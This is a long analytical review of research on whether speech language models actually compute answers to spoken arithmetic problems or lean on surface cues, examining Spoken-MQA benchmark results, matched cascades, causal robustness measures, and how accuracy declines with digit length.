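# Do speech language models compute the answers to spoken arithmetic problems or rely on surface cues?

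## How speech models answer arithmetic questions, and what counts as computing

A speech language model takes audio directly and answers in text or speech. If it hears "what is 26 plus 17" and answers "43", it may have added the two numbers, or it may have learned from its training data that certain words and numbers tend to go with certain answers. The reply looks the same either way. In *Towards Spoken Mathematical Reasoning*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the second possibility about models that did well on the word problems in their benchmark, Spoken-MQA, but badly on its plain sums, and they left the question open.

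Bare arithmetic states only the numbers and the operation, as in "what is 26 plus 17". A word problem puts them in a story. In one from Spoken-MQA, Bobby eats 26 pieces of candy and then 17 more, and the listener has to say how many he ate. Both questions require the same addition, but in the word problem the listener first has to work out that the numbers should be added.

### From sound to answer

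The simplest way for a machine to answer a spoken question is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the question and a text language model answers from the transcript alone. The text model splits the transcript into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and looks up a vector, a long list of values, for each one. It then generates the answer one token at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token and picking one.

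Written numbers can reach the text model in a convenient form. According to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so 26 and 17 are one token each. Longer numbers can be split into several tokens. *ANI* (2026) argues that inconsistent splitting, such as 1234 into "12" and "34", harms calculation.

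A speech language model skips the transcript, so it never has to write down "26". *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. The recording is a very long series of measurements of the sound wave. A speech encoder condenses it into a shorter series of vectors. An adapter, another network that developers typically train from scratch, then reshapes those vectors to suit the text model and often shortens the series again. The text-trained model processes these vectors alongside those for any written tokens and generates its answer as before.

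Speech also gives the text model much less regular input than written tokens do. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) report how much speech each vector covers after the adapter in three openly available models: 40 milliseconds in Qwen2-Audio, 80 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 340 in SALMONN. If a speaker takes half a second to say "seventeen", Qwen2-Audio's text model gets a dozen or so vectors for it and SALMONN's gets one or two. These vectors also differ from speaker to speaker, whereas the written token for 17 always has the same vector.

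Speech language models are meant to avoid the drawbacks of cascades, which, according to Arora and colleagues, discard tone of voice, add delay, and pass the recogniser's mistakes to every later stage. For arithmetic, tone of voice hardly matters. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) defines a task's "acoustic surplus" as the information about the right answer in the audio minus the information about it in the transcript. For a clearly spoken sum, the surplus should be close to zero, so a speech language model should learn almost nothing from the audio that it couldn't get from a good transcript.

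Billa also sets up a fair comparison between the two designs by using a matched cascade, which pairs a speech recogniser with the same text model that the speech language model builds on. If the cascade used a different text model, a gap in scores might only mean that one text model is better at arithmetic than the other.

Either system may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Wei and colleagues asked for these steps by adding an instruction to reason step by step. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models rely heavily on such chains to make up for weak direct arithmetic. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) points out that each step still needs a correct small calculation, so a chain doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

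### Where a number can go wrong

If the model answers "96", it most likely misrecognised "seventeen" as "seventy" and added correctly. Such errors are a real risk with short utterances. *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home* (2023) compared five recognisers on children's speech. Four transcribed one child's "fifty one" as 51, and the other produced "if you want". A cascade's transcript shows this kind of mistake, but a speech language model produces no transcript, so the experimenter needs another way to find out which words it recognised.

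A subtler failure is possible when the sound reaches the text model but the number isn't in a form the model can use. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked up the written token nearest to each adapter vector. For the French "mardi" (Tuesday), the nearest token in their worked example was "Sunday", which is also a day of the week but the wrong one. A similar error with "seventeen" would tell the model only that the number was in the teens, which isn't enough to do a sum. Billa decoded the internal states of a speech model called Ultravox and recovered the topic but not the date, getting "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker had said April 27th 1992.

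Both examples call for some caution because neither comes from an arithmetic task. The decoding methods are also crude and could miss a number that is present. Conversely, a spoken number may look properly encoded but not affect the answer as its written form does. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that spoken and written versions of a question could look alike in a model's middle layers while the late layers, where the answer forms, still favoured the right answer to different degrees.

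A model can also identify the right numbers and operation but miscalculate, answering "33" because it dropped the carry from 6 + 7. In a speech language model, this fault may predate the speech training or result from it. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of damage. Forgetting is the distance between the original text model's next-token predictions and the adapted model's on the same written text. Cross-modal misalignment is the distance between the adapted model's predictions from text and from equivalent speech. Forgetting should also affect typed sums, so if the model gets the typed sum right and the spoken one wrong, the more likely cause is misalignment, which includes the problem of form just described.

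In word problems, a model can also fail by setting up the wrong calculation. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a case in which two DVDs can each be played 1,000 times and have already been played 356 and 135 times. From tidy text, a model calculated that (1000 − 356) + (1000 − 135) = 1509 plays were left. When the same facts came in the run-on style of casual speech, its arithmetic was correct, but it treated 1,000 as the combined limit for both DVDs and got 1000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

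### Telling computing from following a cue

Accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, does not show whether a model computed those answers or relied on surface cues. Distinguishing the two explanations requires definitions that lead to different predictions. A surface cue is a feature of a question that goes with the right answer or operation in familiar data but does not determine it, such as the word "more" for addition. Exact computation is a process whose answer depends on the operands (the numbers in the calculation) and the operation as the arithmetic rule requires, even for operands the model has not seen before.

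The second definition deliberately doesn't specify a method. A person who works out 49 × 51 as 50² − 1 is computing, though not by long multiplication. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some text models represent numbers along a helix and manipulate it to add, which also counts as computing.

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) provides the most careful basis for testing whether a model computes its answers or relies on surface cues. It divides a question into its operands, its operation and its wording. Only the operands and the operation determine the correct result. A model should therefore be sensitive, meaning that its answer changes correctly when the correct result changes, and robust, meaning that its answer stays the same when the correct result does.

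Their measure compares P, the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, with P′, the probabilities after the experimenter alters something. The effect of the alteration is the average of some distance δ(P, P′). In the simplest version, δ is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 if it does not. The total effect of the operands is the effect of replacing them so that the correct result changes too. The direct effect is the effect of replacing them only with others that have the same result, such as 30 + 13 for 26 + 17. A model that computes exactly would have a total effect near one and a direct effect of zero. Neither figure means much alone, since a model that always replied "43" would also have a direct effect of zero.

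Unlike ordinary scoring, the direct effect picks up the influence of individual operands. In Stolfo and colleagues' example, a model may get 100 + 100 right partly because it is familiar with the number 100.

For the spoken question, the predictions look like this.

| New question | If the model computes | If it follows a cue |
|---|---|---|
| What is 26 plus 18? | 44 | Possibly still 43, if the question sounds like a remembered one |
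| What is 30 plus 13? | 43 | May differ, if 26 and 17 were the familiar part |
| Add 17 to 26. | 43 | May differ, if the phrasing was the familiar part |
| Bobby ate 26 candies, 17 more than Ann. How many did Ann eat? | 9 | 43, if "more" triggers addition |
| What is 48,317 plus 26,954? | 75,271 | A guess, perhaps of about the right size |

The predictions in the right-hand column are conditional because a cue explanation predicts nothing until we specify the cue. The Bobby and Ann question is the strongest test in the table because we know both the cue and the wrong answer it should produce. An error on the five-digit sum is much weaker evidence of cue use, since a model that does add may still drop a carry or misrecognize a digit.

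### What a cue might supply

A surface cue can determine which operation a model uses. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built a solver that had no access to word order and found that it usually attended to a single word. When asked how many letters John delivered if he left 3 at every house and visited 8 houses, it attended to "every" and multiplied. When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked how many houses he visited, it again attended to "every" and produced 3 × 24. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, describe similar behavior in schoolchildren, called "direct translation", in which pupils turn keywords and numbers straight into an equation. They cite a French study in which most first- and second-graders calculated a ship's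 captain's age from the 26 sheep and 10 goats on board.

Patel and colleagues' solver only had to produce an equation and was scored on that equation's value, so it never did a sum itself. A speech language model has to produce the answer, 43. The word "more" can indicate that it should add, but not what 26 and 17 add up to. If a model answers the problem about Bobby's candy correctly but fails on the same sum without the story, a keyword for the operation cannot be the whole explanation.

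A model could answer an arithmetic question by recalling the answer. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that a language model given "three plus two is" does not calculate at all, and has merely learned that "five" usually comes next. That is plausible for three plus two, but too strong as a general account, because a network trained to predict the next word might do so by calculating. There are also too many possible sums to memorize. A large model could well store the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but not those of all 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers.

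A model can, however, memorize a whole story problem, including its answer. This can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the text model was trained on the written problem about Bobby's candy, it may recall the answer, 43, even when the problem is read aloud. Stolfo and colleagues therefore say that test problems should ideally be ones the model has never seen.

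A cue may also give the rough size of the answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two older text models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, confidently got the first digit of 592 × 392 (232,064) right but could not get the last, which requires only 2 × 2. Rounding to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, so a rough estimate would be enough to get the leading 2. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that one unit in another text model responds to results between roughly 240 and 270.

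### Between the poles

A rough estimate of an answer's size can yield the exact answer when combined with other partial rules. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, so numbers ending in 6 and 7 always have a sum ending in 3. If a model also estimates that 26 + 17 is in the forties, the answer can only be 43. More generally, the correct last digit and an estimate off by less than five are enough to determine any whole-number answer. Is a model that works this way computing? Its answers depend on the operands as the rules of addition require wherever its estimates are close enough. With longer numbers, the estimates will eventually be too coarse, and the answers will stop following those rules.

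*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained two text models to multiply three- to five-digit numbers and found that they learned the first and last digits of the products well and the middle ones poorly. The middle digits depend on many partial products and carries, and no simple rule about size or endings can predict them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, classifies such findings as superficial pattern-matching in place of arithmetic algorithms. That seems too blunt for the last digit, because the pattern that predicts it is also the algorithm for computing it.

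Exact computation can also involve memory. A model that writes "6 plus 7 is 13, carry the 1" may be recalling that 6 plus 7 is 13, as most adults do. If it then carries correctly for numbers that weren't in its training data, the procedure is exact even though it uses recalled sums. A single model may add two-digit numbers exactly, estimate four-digit products, and choose the operation by keyword in word problems. Anyone who claims that a model computes therefore has to specify the operation, the maximum length of the numbers, the wordings, and whether the question was typed or spoken.

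## The benchmark result that raised the question

Spoken-MQA contains 2,769 maths problems in spoken English. Wei and colleagues compiled it in May 2025 from existing collections, and its four parts differ in more than difficulty.

The 273 bare arithmetic questions were originally voice assistant commands from *Timers and Such* (Lugosch, Papreja and colleagues, 2021), a collection of recordings of people saying numbers in context, for example to set an alarm, convert a unit or do a sum. A script inserted random numbers into a few set phrases, and volunteers read the results aloud, most of them through a website. The questions Wei and colleagues quote from the collection include "What's 37.67 minus 75.7?"

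The 594 single-step word problems, like the one about Bobby's candy, each need one operation. They come from AddSub, SingleOp and part of SVAMP, the set that Patel and colleagues made by altering existing word problems. The 1,402 multi-step problems come from the rest of SVAMP and from GSM8K, a large set of grade-school problems. The SVAMP problems were grouped by the number of operations in their solutions.

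The last 500 problems also require mathematical knowledge. One is to find the smallest positive integer that is divisible by 7 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. These problems come from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions full of written formulas, which can be ambiguous when read aloud. For example, "the magnitude of z minus w" could mean |z − w| or |z| − w. When OpenAI's GPT-4o converted 100 sampled problems into spoken form, human annotators judged 32 of them potentially ambiguous, so Wei and colleagues kept only problems that passed a check for ambiguity.

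The word problems and knowledge problems existed only as text, so a speech synthesizer called Coqui generated their audio. The bare sums are the only part of the benchmark with human voices.

Wei and colleagues tested seven cascades, all using the recogniser Whisper-Large-V3, and seven speech language models. Every system had to reason step by step, but only the final answer counted, so a model could get the point despite faulty steps or lose it through a slip in the last line after reasoning well.

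### Sums against stories

These are the results for eight of the fourteen systems, as percentages of correct answers.

| System | Bare arithmetic | Single-step word problems | Multi-step word problems | Knowledge problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox (speech) | 45.4 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 36.6 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (speech) | 38.8 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio (speech) | 46.9 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
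| GPT-4o-audio (speech) | 71.8 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Whisper + Llama-3.1-8B (cascade) | 67.0 | 87.2 | 77.6 | 36.4 |
| Whisper + Gemma-2-9B (cascade) | 66.7 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 46.6 |
| Whisper + Mistral-7B (cascade) | 19.8 | 76.9 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-Math-7B (cascade) | 77.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 72.4 |

Ultravox and Phi-4-Multimodal solved close to 90% of single-step word problems but fewer than half of the bare arithmetic problems. This seems odd, since every single-step word problem contains an arithmetic problem. Even more oddly, Qwen2-Audio was slightly better than either of them at bare arithmetic but solved only 19.2% of the multi-step problems, while they solved nearly 80%.

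But all fourteen systems did worse on the sums than on single-step word problems, including GPT-4o-audio, the best of the speech models. The cascade with Mistral-7B had the widest gap, 57 points. Poor transcripts can't be the main reason, because the other six text models worked from the same recogniser's output and got between 61% and 77% of the sums right. So if this kind of gap is evidence of pattern matching in Ultravox, it is at least as much evidence of pattern matching in a text model that reads a transcript.

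The more telling comparison is between Ultravox and its matched cascade, which uses the same text model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ultravox's speech encoder also comes from a faster variant of the cascade's Whisper recogniser. On bare arithmetic, the cascade scores 67.0% and Ultravox 45.4%. On each of the other three kinds of problem, the two systems are within one percentage point of each other.

The cascade does 20 points worse on sums than on single-step word problems, and Ultravox does 42 points worse, so about half of Ultravox's gap is present without any speech model. Only the other half needs an explanation specific to speech. Surface cues are not an obvious explanation for that half, because Ultravox does no better on word problems than the same text model with a transcript, so its success there needs no special explanation. A simpler reading is that Ultravox kept most of Llama's ability to solve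 word problems and has some additional trouble with short spoken sums. We can't tell from the scores whether that trouble is in hearing the numbers or in calculating with them.

### From the scores to "pattern matching"

Wei and colleagues first considered whether the numbers were too big. They split the arithmetic questions into short-digit problems, with numbers of up to three digits, and long-digit problems, with numbers of four or more. They meant the short-digit group to be comparable to the word problems. They then compared several cascades with Ultravox and Phi-4-Multimodal, the two open models that had done best on word problems. Both speech models did worse than the cascades on short-digit and long-digit problems.

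From this they inferred that large numbers could not be the only cause of the low arithmetic scores. Limits in the speech encoder or in the models' arithmetic might also contribute. They also suggested that, because the models did poorly even with short numbers, their good results on word problems "may be driven by superficial pattern matching". They wrote that further investigation is needed to determine whether the models grasp the logic of the operations or exploit shallow correlations.

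The introduction to the same paper is less careful. It describes the poor arithmetic results as "indicating a lack of genuine mathematical understanding despite surface-level competence", omitting both the "may" and the speech encoder that appear in the analysis. The data support only the more cautious wording in the analysis, but someone who read only the introduction would think that the experiment had settled the question.

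Even the cautious version makes a large inference, using failure on one set of questions to doubt success on another. If Ultravox often misheard short sums but heard stories well, it would get these scores even if it computed every answer in the stories. The pattern-matching account is also incomplete, because keywords can't supply the numerical answers. The single-step set includes some SVAMP problems, which Patel and colleagues designed to expose solvers that rely on keywords. A separate score on those would have been a more direct test than the pooled 87.7%, but Wei and colleagues don't report one.

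A training experiment in the same paper gives some evidence about the encoder. Wei and colleagues trained Phi-4-Multimodal further on 500,000 maths questions read out by Coqui. They kept the encoder and the text model's original weights fixed, and trained only a small set of add-on weights and the adapter that connects the encoder to the text model. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 56.4% on the sums and from 27.2% to 52.2% on the knowledge problems. It rose less on word problems, from 86.4% to 87.5% on single-step ones and from 77.7% to 80.1% on multi-step ones.

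The encoder was the same before and after, so it must already have been passing on enough information for most of the sums that the model newly got right. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The experiment can't separate the other possible causes, because a better adapter would help the model recognize the numbers and the add-on weights might help it calculate. The small gain on word problems doesn't show that they depend on some other skill, because the model was already close to the best cascade there, at 88.2%, and had little room to improve.

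### How the two sets of questions differ

A gap between the bare sums and the word problems is hard to interpret because they differ in much more than the presence of a story.

The bare sums use harder numbers than the word problems. Wei and colleagues describe the word problems as involving numbers of one to three digits, whereas well over half of the bare sums fall into the long-digit group. Many of the sums also have decimals, and some have negative answers. To solve 37.67 minus 75.7, a model must line up decimals of different lengths and produce the exact negative answer, −38.03. A word problem about counting pieces of candy would not have an answer like this. Splitting the sums by digit length removes only part of the difference, because short-digit sums can still have decimals and negative answers. For example, 3.7 minus 8.2 would be a short-digit problem whether or not digits after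 the decimal point count, which the definition does not specify.

The mix of operations differs too. AddSub has only addition and subtraction, while SingleOp also has multiplication and division. The bare sums include all four operations on numbers a script chose at random. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes far more work than adding them, so a few such questions could lower the average considerably, but Wei and colleagues don't give scores by operation.

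Lugosch and colleagues labeled "what's 37.67 minus 75.7" with the two numbers and the word "minus", but not the result, because their task was to understand commands, not carry them out. The correct answers must therefore have come later, from Wei and colleagues, who describe the scoring only as a comparison between the model's final answer and the true one. Random numbers seldom divide evenly, so whether an answer of 2.71 matches 2.714 in the answer key depends on a rounding rule that their description doesn't include. Word problems with small whole-number answers rarely raise this issue.

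The voices are also very different. Coqui reads every word problem clearly and uniformly, while the people who read the sums had different accents, microphones and rooms. Lugosch and colleagues list the English proficiency of the speakers in 84 of the recording sessions, and only 24 of those sessions were by self-described native speakers. They removed unusable recordings, but they report that keeping every recording on which a recogniser's word error rate was below 100% would have left nearly the same set. Whisper transcribed these voices well enough that correct transcripts would have raised the cascades' arithmetic scores by less than five points, but a speech language model may not handle them as well.

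Mishearing a word matters more in a short problem. The average sum has 4.5 words, against 29.3 for a single-step word problem and 51.5 for a multi-step one. In "what's 37.67 minus 75.7", mishearing either number or "minus" makes the answer wrong. A listener can miss most of the words in a word problem and still solve it if they catch the numbers, and the other words give both a speech recogniser and a speech model more context.

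All of these differences could make the sums harder for a model that computes. Another difference favors the other explanation, because AddSub, SingleOp, SVAMP and GSM8K are public text datasets that include the answers, while *Timers and Such* is also public but doesn't include answers. Contamination could therefore raise the scores on word problems but not on sums. It would have to be extensive to account for scores near 90%, and the matched cascade would benefit just as much as Ultravox.

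To remove these differences together, an experimenter would have to put the same numbers into both forms and have the same voice read them.

### Later scores

Several groups have since used Spoken-MQA to test newer speech models, and three report results for short and long sums separately. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that alternates two tokens of spoken reply with eight tokens of silent reasoning. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for one speech model to reason before or while it talks. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) tested successive versions of a model for Southeast Asian languages alongside two Qwen models.

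| Model | Reported by | Short sums | Long sums | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Xie and colleagues | 90.0 | 49.1 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Mini-Omni-Reasoner | Xie and colleagues | 92.9 | 66.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| Step-Audio 2 | Wu and colleagues | 89.0 | 52.6 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Mind-Paced model, answering directly | Wu and colleagues | 71.0 | 34.1 | 88.0 | 67.8 |
| Mind-Paced model, reasoning first | Wu and colleagues | 90.0 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
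| MERaLiON M2-AL | MERaLiON Team | 90 | 50 | 68 | 36 |
| MERaLiON M2O-ML-r1 | MERaLiON Team | 64 | 41 | 87 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MERaLiON Team | 93 | 88 | 88 | 81 |

The contrast that started the discussion no longer holds in general for short numbers. Four of these eight models did better on short sums than on single-step word problems. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's weakness in arithmetic is almost entirely on long numbers, which an overall arithmetic score would not show. Qwen3-Omni, a larger model, scored at least as well on long sums as on word problems. The original argument for pattern matching was based on poor results on short sums, so it does not apply in these cases, though this does not prove that the models compute the answers.

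Mini-Omni-Reasoner and the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-Math score almost the same on short and long sums together, at 77.25% and 77.3%. Xie and colleagues mistakenly compare the cascade's 77.3% on all the sums with Mini-Omni-Reasoner's 92.9% on the short ones. The four-point lead over the best cascade that they claim elsewhere doesn't appear in their table. Mini-Omni-Reasoner does improve on the model they started from, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which got 87.0% of the short sums and 48.0% of the long ones.

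It is unclear how many of the sums are short. Xie and colleagues list 118 short and 155 long, but the averages Wu and colleagues report for their own models are consistent only with about 100 short and 173 long. With the second split, Mini-Omni-Reasoner's average would fall to about 76%. Either way, the groups are so small that a difference of a few points between models may be due to chance.

The two MERaLiON models are an earlier and a later stage of one line of development. M2-AL, the team's audio model, is strong on short sums and weak on story problems, while M2O-ML-r1 is the reverse. Adding vision to M2-AL produced a version that got only 67% of the short sums and 63% of the single-step problems. A multilingual version then got 84% of the single-step problems but still only 71% of the short sums. Training on written reasoning then produced M2O-ML-r1.

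So either ability can improve or decline without the other. M2-AL could do short sums but evidently struggled to work out which sum a story called for. Its text model is a version of Gemma-2-9B, which solved 88.2% of the single-step problems and 81.7% of the multi-step ones in a cascade, so the later training may have restored an ability that the text model had from the start. The drop from 90% to 67% on short sums is harder to explain. General speech recognition barely changed, with an error rate on a standard test of read English of 2.5% before and 2.4% after. The model may still have become worse at recognizing numbers, which the test could miss because ordinary sentences contain few of them.

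Reasoning produced the largest change in the table. Wu and colleagues built two versions of a model on Step-Audio 2. One answered directly, and the other first wrote out a full chain of thought, which added 762 tokens before the reply began. The direct version showed a similar contrast to Ultravox, scoring 71.0% on short sums and 88.0% on single-step problems. With reasoning, the score on long sums rose from 34.1% to 88.4% and the contrast almost vanished. Both versions share a text model and received the same recordings, so speech recognition errors are unlikely to explain most of the direct version's mistakes, although writing the numbers down may itself help a model identify them correctly. Because the numbers are random and the source labels contain no answers, a model would find it very hard to score 88.4% by recalling answers or roughly estimating their size.

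The results of a variant that starts speaking before it has reasoned support this. It answered only 71.7% of the long sums correctly, but 96.0% of the single-step problems. Wu and colleagues observed that the early part of a chain of thought for a word problem mostly restates the question, so a model loses little by speaking during that part. With a bare sum, the opening words of the reply may already have to contain the answer.

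Prompting a model to reason, as opposed to training it to, can lower its accuracy. When Xie and colleagues added the instruction to think step by step, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on short sums dropped from 61.0% to 43.0%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 90.0% to 83.0%. The original study used an instruction of this kind for all its scores, which may have made some speech models look worse at arithmetic than they were. Other differences in set-up also affect the scores. With the instruction, Xie and colleagues measured 36.3% for Qwen2-Audio on all the sums, while Wei and colleagues had found 46.9%.

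Leaving out the instruction doesn't stop a model from reasoning, either. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 63.6% overall with the instruction and 63.7% without it, but they note that this model speaks its whole chain of reasoning by default. In *Thinking-while-speaking*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) forced the same model to give only the final answer, and it scored 42.15%. It scored 70.11% when it reasoned first, and 74.43% with their method, which inserts reasoning between stretches of speech. These are averages over the sums and word problems, weighted by the number of questions. Bare arithmetic makes up only 12% of the questions, so the averages show little about performance on it. They also aren't comparable with the averages in the original study, which count each of the four categories equally and include the knowledge problems.

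The most recent results, from September 2026, are in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*. Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired a speech model with a smaller one that makes short spoken remarks while the main model reasons silently. The system solved 91.6% of the single-step problems and 83.6% of the multi-step ones, compared with 86.0% and 63.0% for a version trained to reply without reasoning. GPT-4o judged each answer by majority vote. Ao and colleagues used only the word problems, however, so their scores can't show whether a model that does this well on word problems would still have trouble with a bare calculation such as "what's 37.67 minus 75.7".

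## Splitting problems by digit length

A digit-length split compares accuracy on problems with shorter and longer numbers. A model that recalls sums from its training data should do much better with short numbers, because most long sums will never have appeared in that data. But a model that calculates should also do worse with long numbers, since it has more spoken digits to recognize and more chances to make an error. The split can therefore distinguish recall from calculation only if accuracy declines differently in the two cases.

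### Building the split

The experimenter should pick a length first and then draw random numbers of that length, because drawing from all numbers up to 99,999 would produce five-digit numbers nine times out of ten. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested typed addition on 100 pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. With 100 problems, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a small difference between neighboring lengths could easily be due to chance.

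Each problem also needs its own recording. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put ten problems in each prompt and found that answers within one reply tended to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of problems.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small text models on every product of numbers with up to two digits, but had to sample longer ones randomly because the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 810,000 for two three-digit numbers. The same growth limits what a model can memorize, so Spoken-MQA's short group, with numbers of up to three digits, probably mixes sums that a model could have memorized with many that it couldn't. Some long sums, such as 10,000 + 20,000, are also common, but random sampling rarely picks them.

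When problems are split by digit length, only length should differ between the groups, but other features, such as the number of carries, tend to change with it. The sum 52,413 + 31,265 has no carries, while 58,967 + 34,875 has a carry out of every column but the leftmost. Bolton and colleagues found that, among products of the same size, accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. Zeros may explain some of this drop, because products without carries, such as 40 × 22, often contain them.

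Zeros matter even more in speech than in writing. Both 70,000 and 77,777 have five digits, but the first takes two words to say and the second takes seven. The first is also much easier to add. An experimenter can exclude zeros or put the same number of them in every problem of a given length.

Whole numbers and decimals should have separate curves, and so should different operations. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n column sums, but multiplying them by the school method takes n² single-digit products, which is 9 for three-digit numbers and 64 for eight-digit ones.

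### What a faulty procedure predicts

Suppose a model adds column by column and gets each column wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all N columns right with probability (1 − p)^N. With a 2% error rate per column, its accuracy would fall from 94% on three columns to 85% on eight, even though it uses the same procedure for both.

Mishearing also becomes more likely as numbers get longer. Two three-digit numbers contain six digits, and two six-digit numbers contain twelve. If the model hears each digit correctly 98% of the time, it hears all six correctly 89% of the time and all twelve 78% of the time. This is a simplification, because people say "four hundred seventeen" rather than "four, one, seven", but longer numbers still give the model more to mishear.

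The table shows the expected accuracy on addition if both error rates are 2%.

| Digits in each number | Only calculation errors | Only hearing errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| 6 | 89% | 78% | 70% |
| 8 | 85% | 72% | 62% |

A decline in accuracy with length therefore isn't enough to show that a model relies on surface cues, or to identify which fault is responsible. If q is the chance of mishearing a digit, accuracy on n-digit sums is ((1 − p)(1 − q)²)^n. A curve of accuracy against length can be used to estimate only the product (1 − p)(1 − q)², and many combinations of p and q give the same product. Typing the same sums removes the chance of mishearing, so accuracy becomes (1 − p)^n.

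The formula does make one prediction that could distinguish calculation from memory, which is that each extra digit should reduce accuracy by the same proportion, so accuracy should decline gradually. A model that depended on memorized sums would be nearly perfect at one or two digits and fail almost completely a few digits later. But accuracy can also drop sharply when memory has little to do with it.

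### Sharp drops without memorized answers

Hou and colleagues gave five leading models of 2025 tasks that repeat one operation many times. The simplest task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Each replacement depends only on the letter being replaced, and no model could have memorized the answers for long random strings. The models also added numbers and multiplied strings of symbols from quantum physics. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed near 100% for a while, then fell faster than it would if every step had the same, independent chance of error. The length at which accuracy fell to half ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

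The formula for accuracy over N steps is exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. If α is 1, this is the ordinary curve for independent errors. The fitted values of α were all between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a slight increase compounds over a hundred steps. Three other formulas with a similar bend fit the data about as well, so the experiment establishes that accuracy drops sharply but not that this formula explains why.

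*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that at each step of a long sum, a model attends slightly to all the irrelevant digits as well as to the few it needs. In this account, the resulting small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong digit once their total crosses a threshold. The predicted accuracy for a task of length c is γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The two adjustable parameters are r, the noise rate, and q, roughly the number of wrong alternatives that compete with the right one.

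When q is 2, this reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With an illustrative value of r = 0.0005, accuracy is 99% at length 20, 89% at length 30 and 43% at length 60. If errors were independent, accuracy of 89% at length 30 would fall only to 80% at length 60.

The formula fitted most of their results, which came from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. In some tasks, accuracy collapsed at long lengths even though the prompt spelled out the algorithm. They therefore argue that a collapse does not necessarily mean reasoning has failed.

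The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied too erratically with length to fit the formula. The results did fit when the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Gemini had been using different methods at different lengths. If so, a single model might recall or estimate some answers and compute others. Experimenters could look for this in speech by comparing a model's answers when it is free to use any method with its answers when the prompt prescribes one.

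Bie and colleagues found evidence that seems to favor independent errors after all. Many mistakes in their addition tests occurred at what they call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. They selected sums with exactly 15 such columns and counted how many of these the model got right before its first error. For several models, the counts were close to what independent errors would produce. But these sums were all around 75 digits long, so the test couldn't detect an error rate that rises with length. Errors may well be independent within a sum and still be more frequent in longer sums.

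Their results also show why splitting problems only into short and long can mislead. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter group at the end of any other length. A researcher comparing three-digit with four-digit numbers could mistake this effect for a limit on memory. The effect might partly persist when a speech language model writes its answer, because the answer contains digit tokens even though the spoken question does not.

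### The same products typed, pictured and spoken

The most direct evidence on digit length in speech comes from Balter and colleagues, who generated 10,000 multiplication problems and gave each one to models as text, as an image and, for models that accept audio, as speech. In some tests, they also spelled out the numbers as words.

They built the numbers from templates that fix the position of the zeros. One template produces two random digits, another a digit followed by two zeros, and another a zero between two other digits. This let them vary how much work a problem takes separately from the length of its numbers. The templates they list stop at three digits, but the results cover much harder problems, so they must also have used longer templates.

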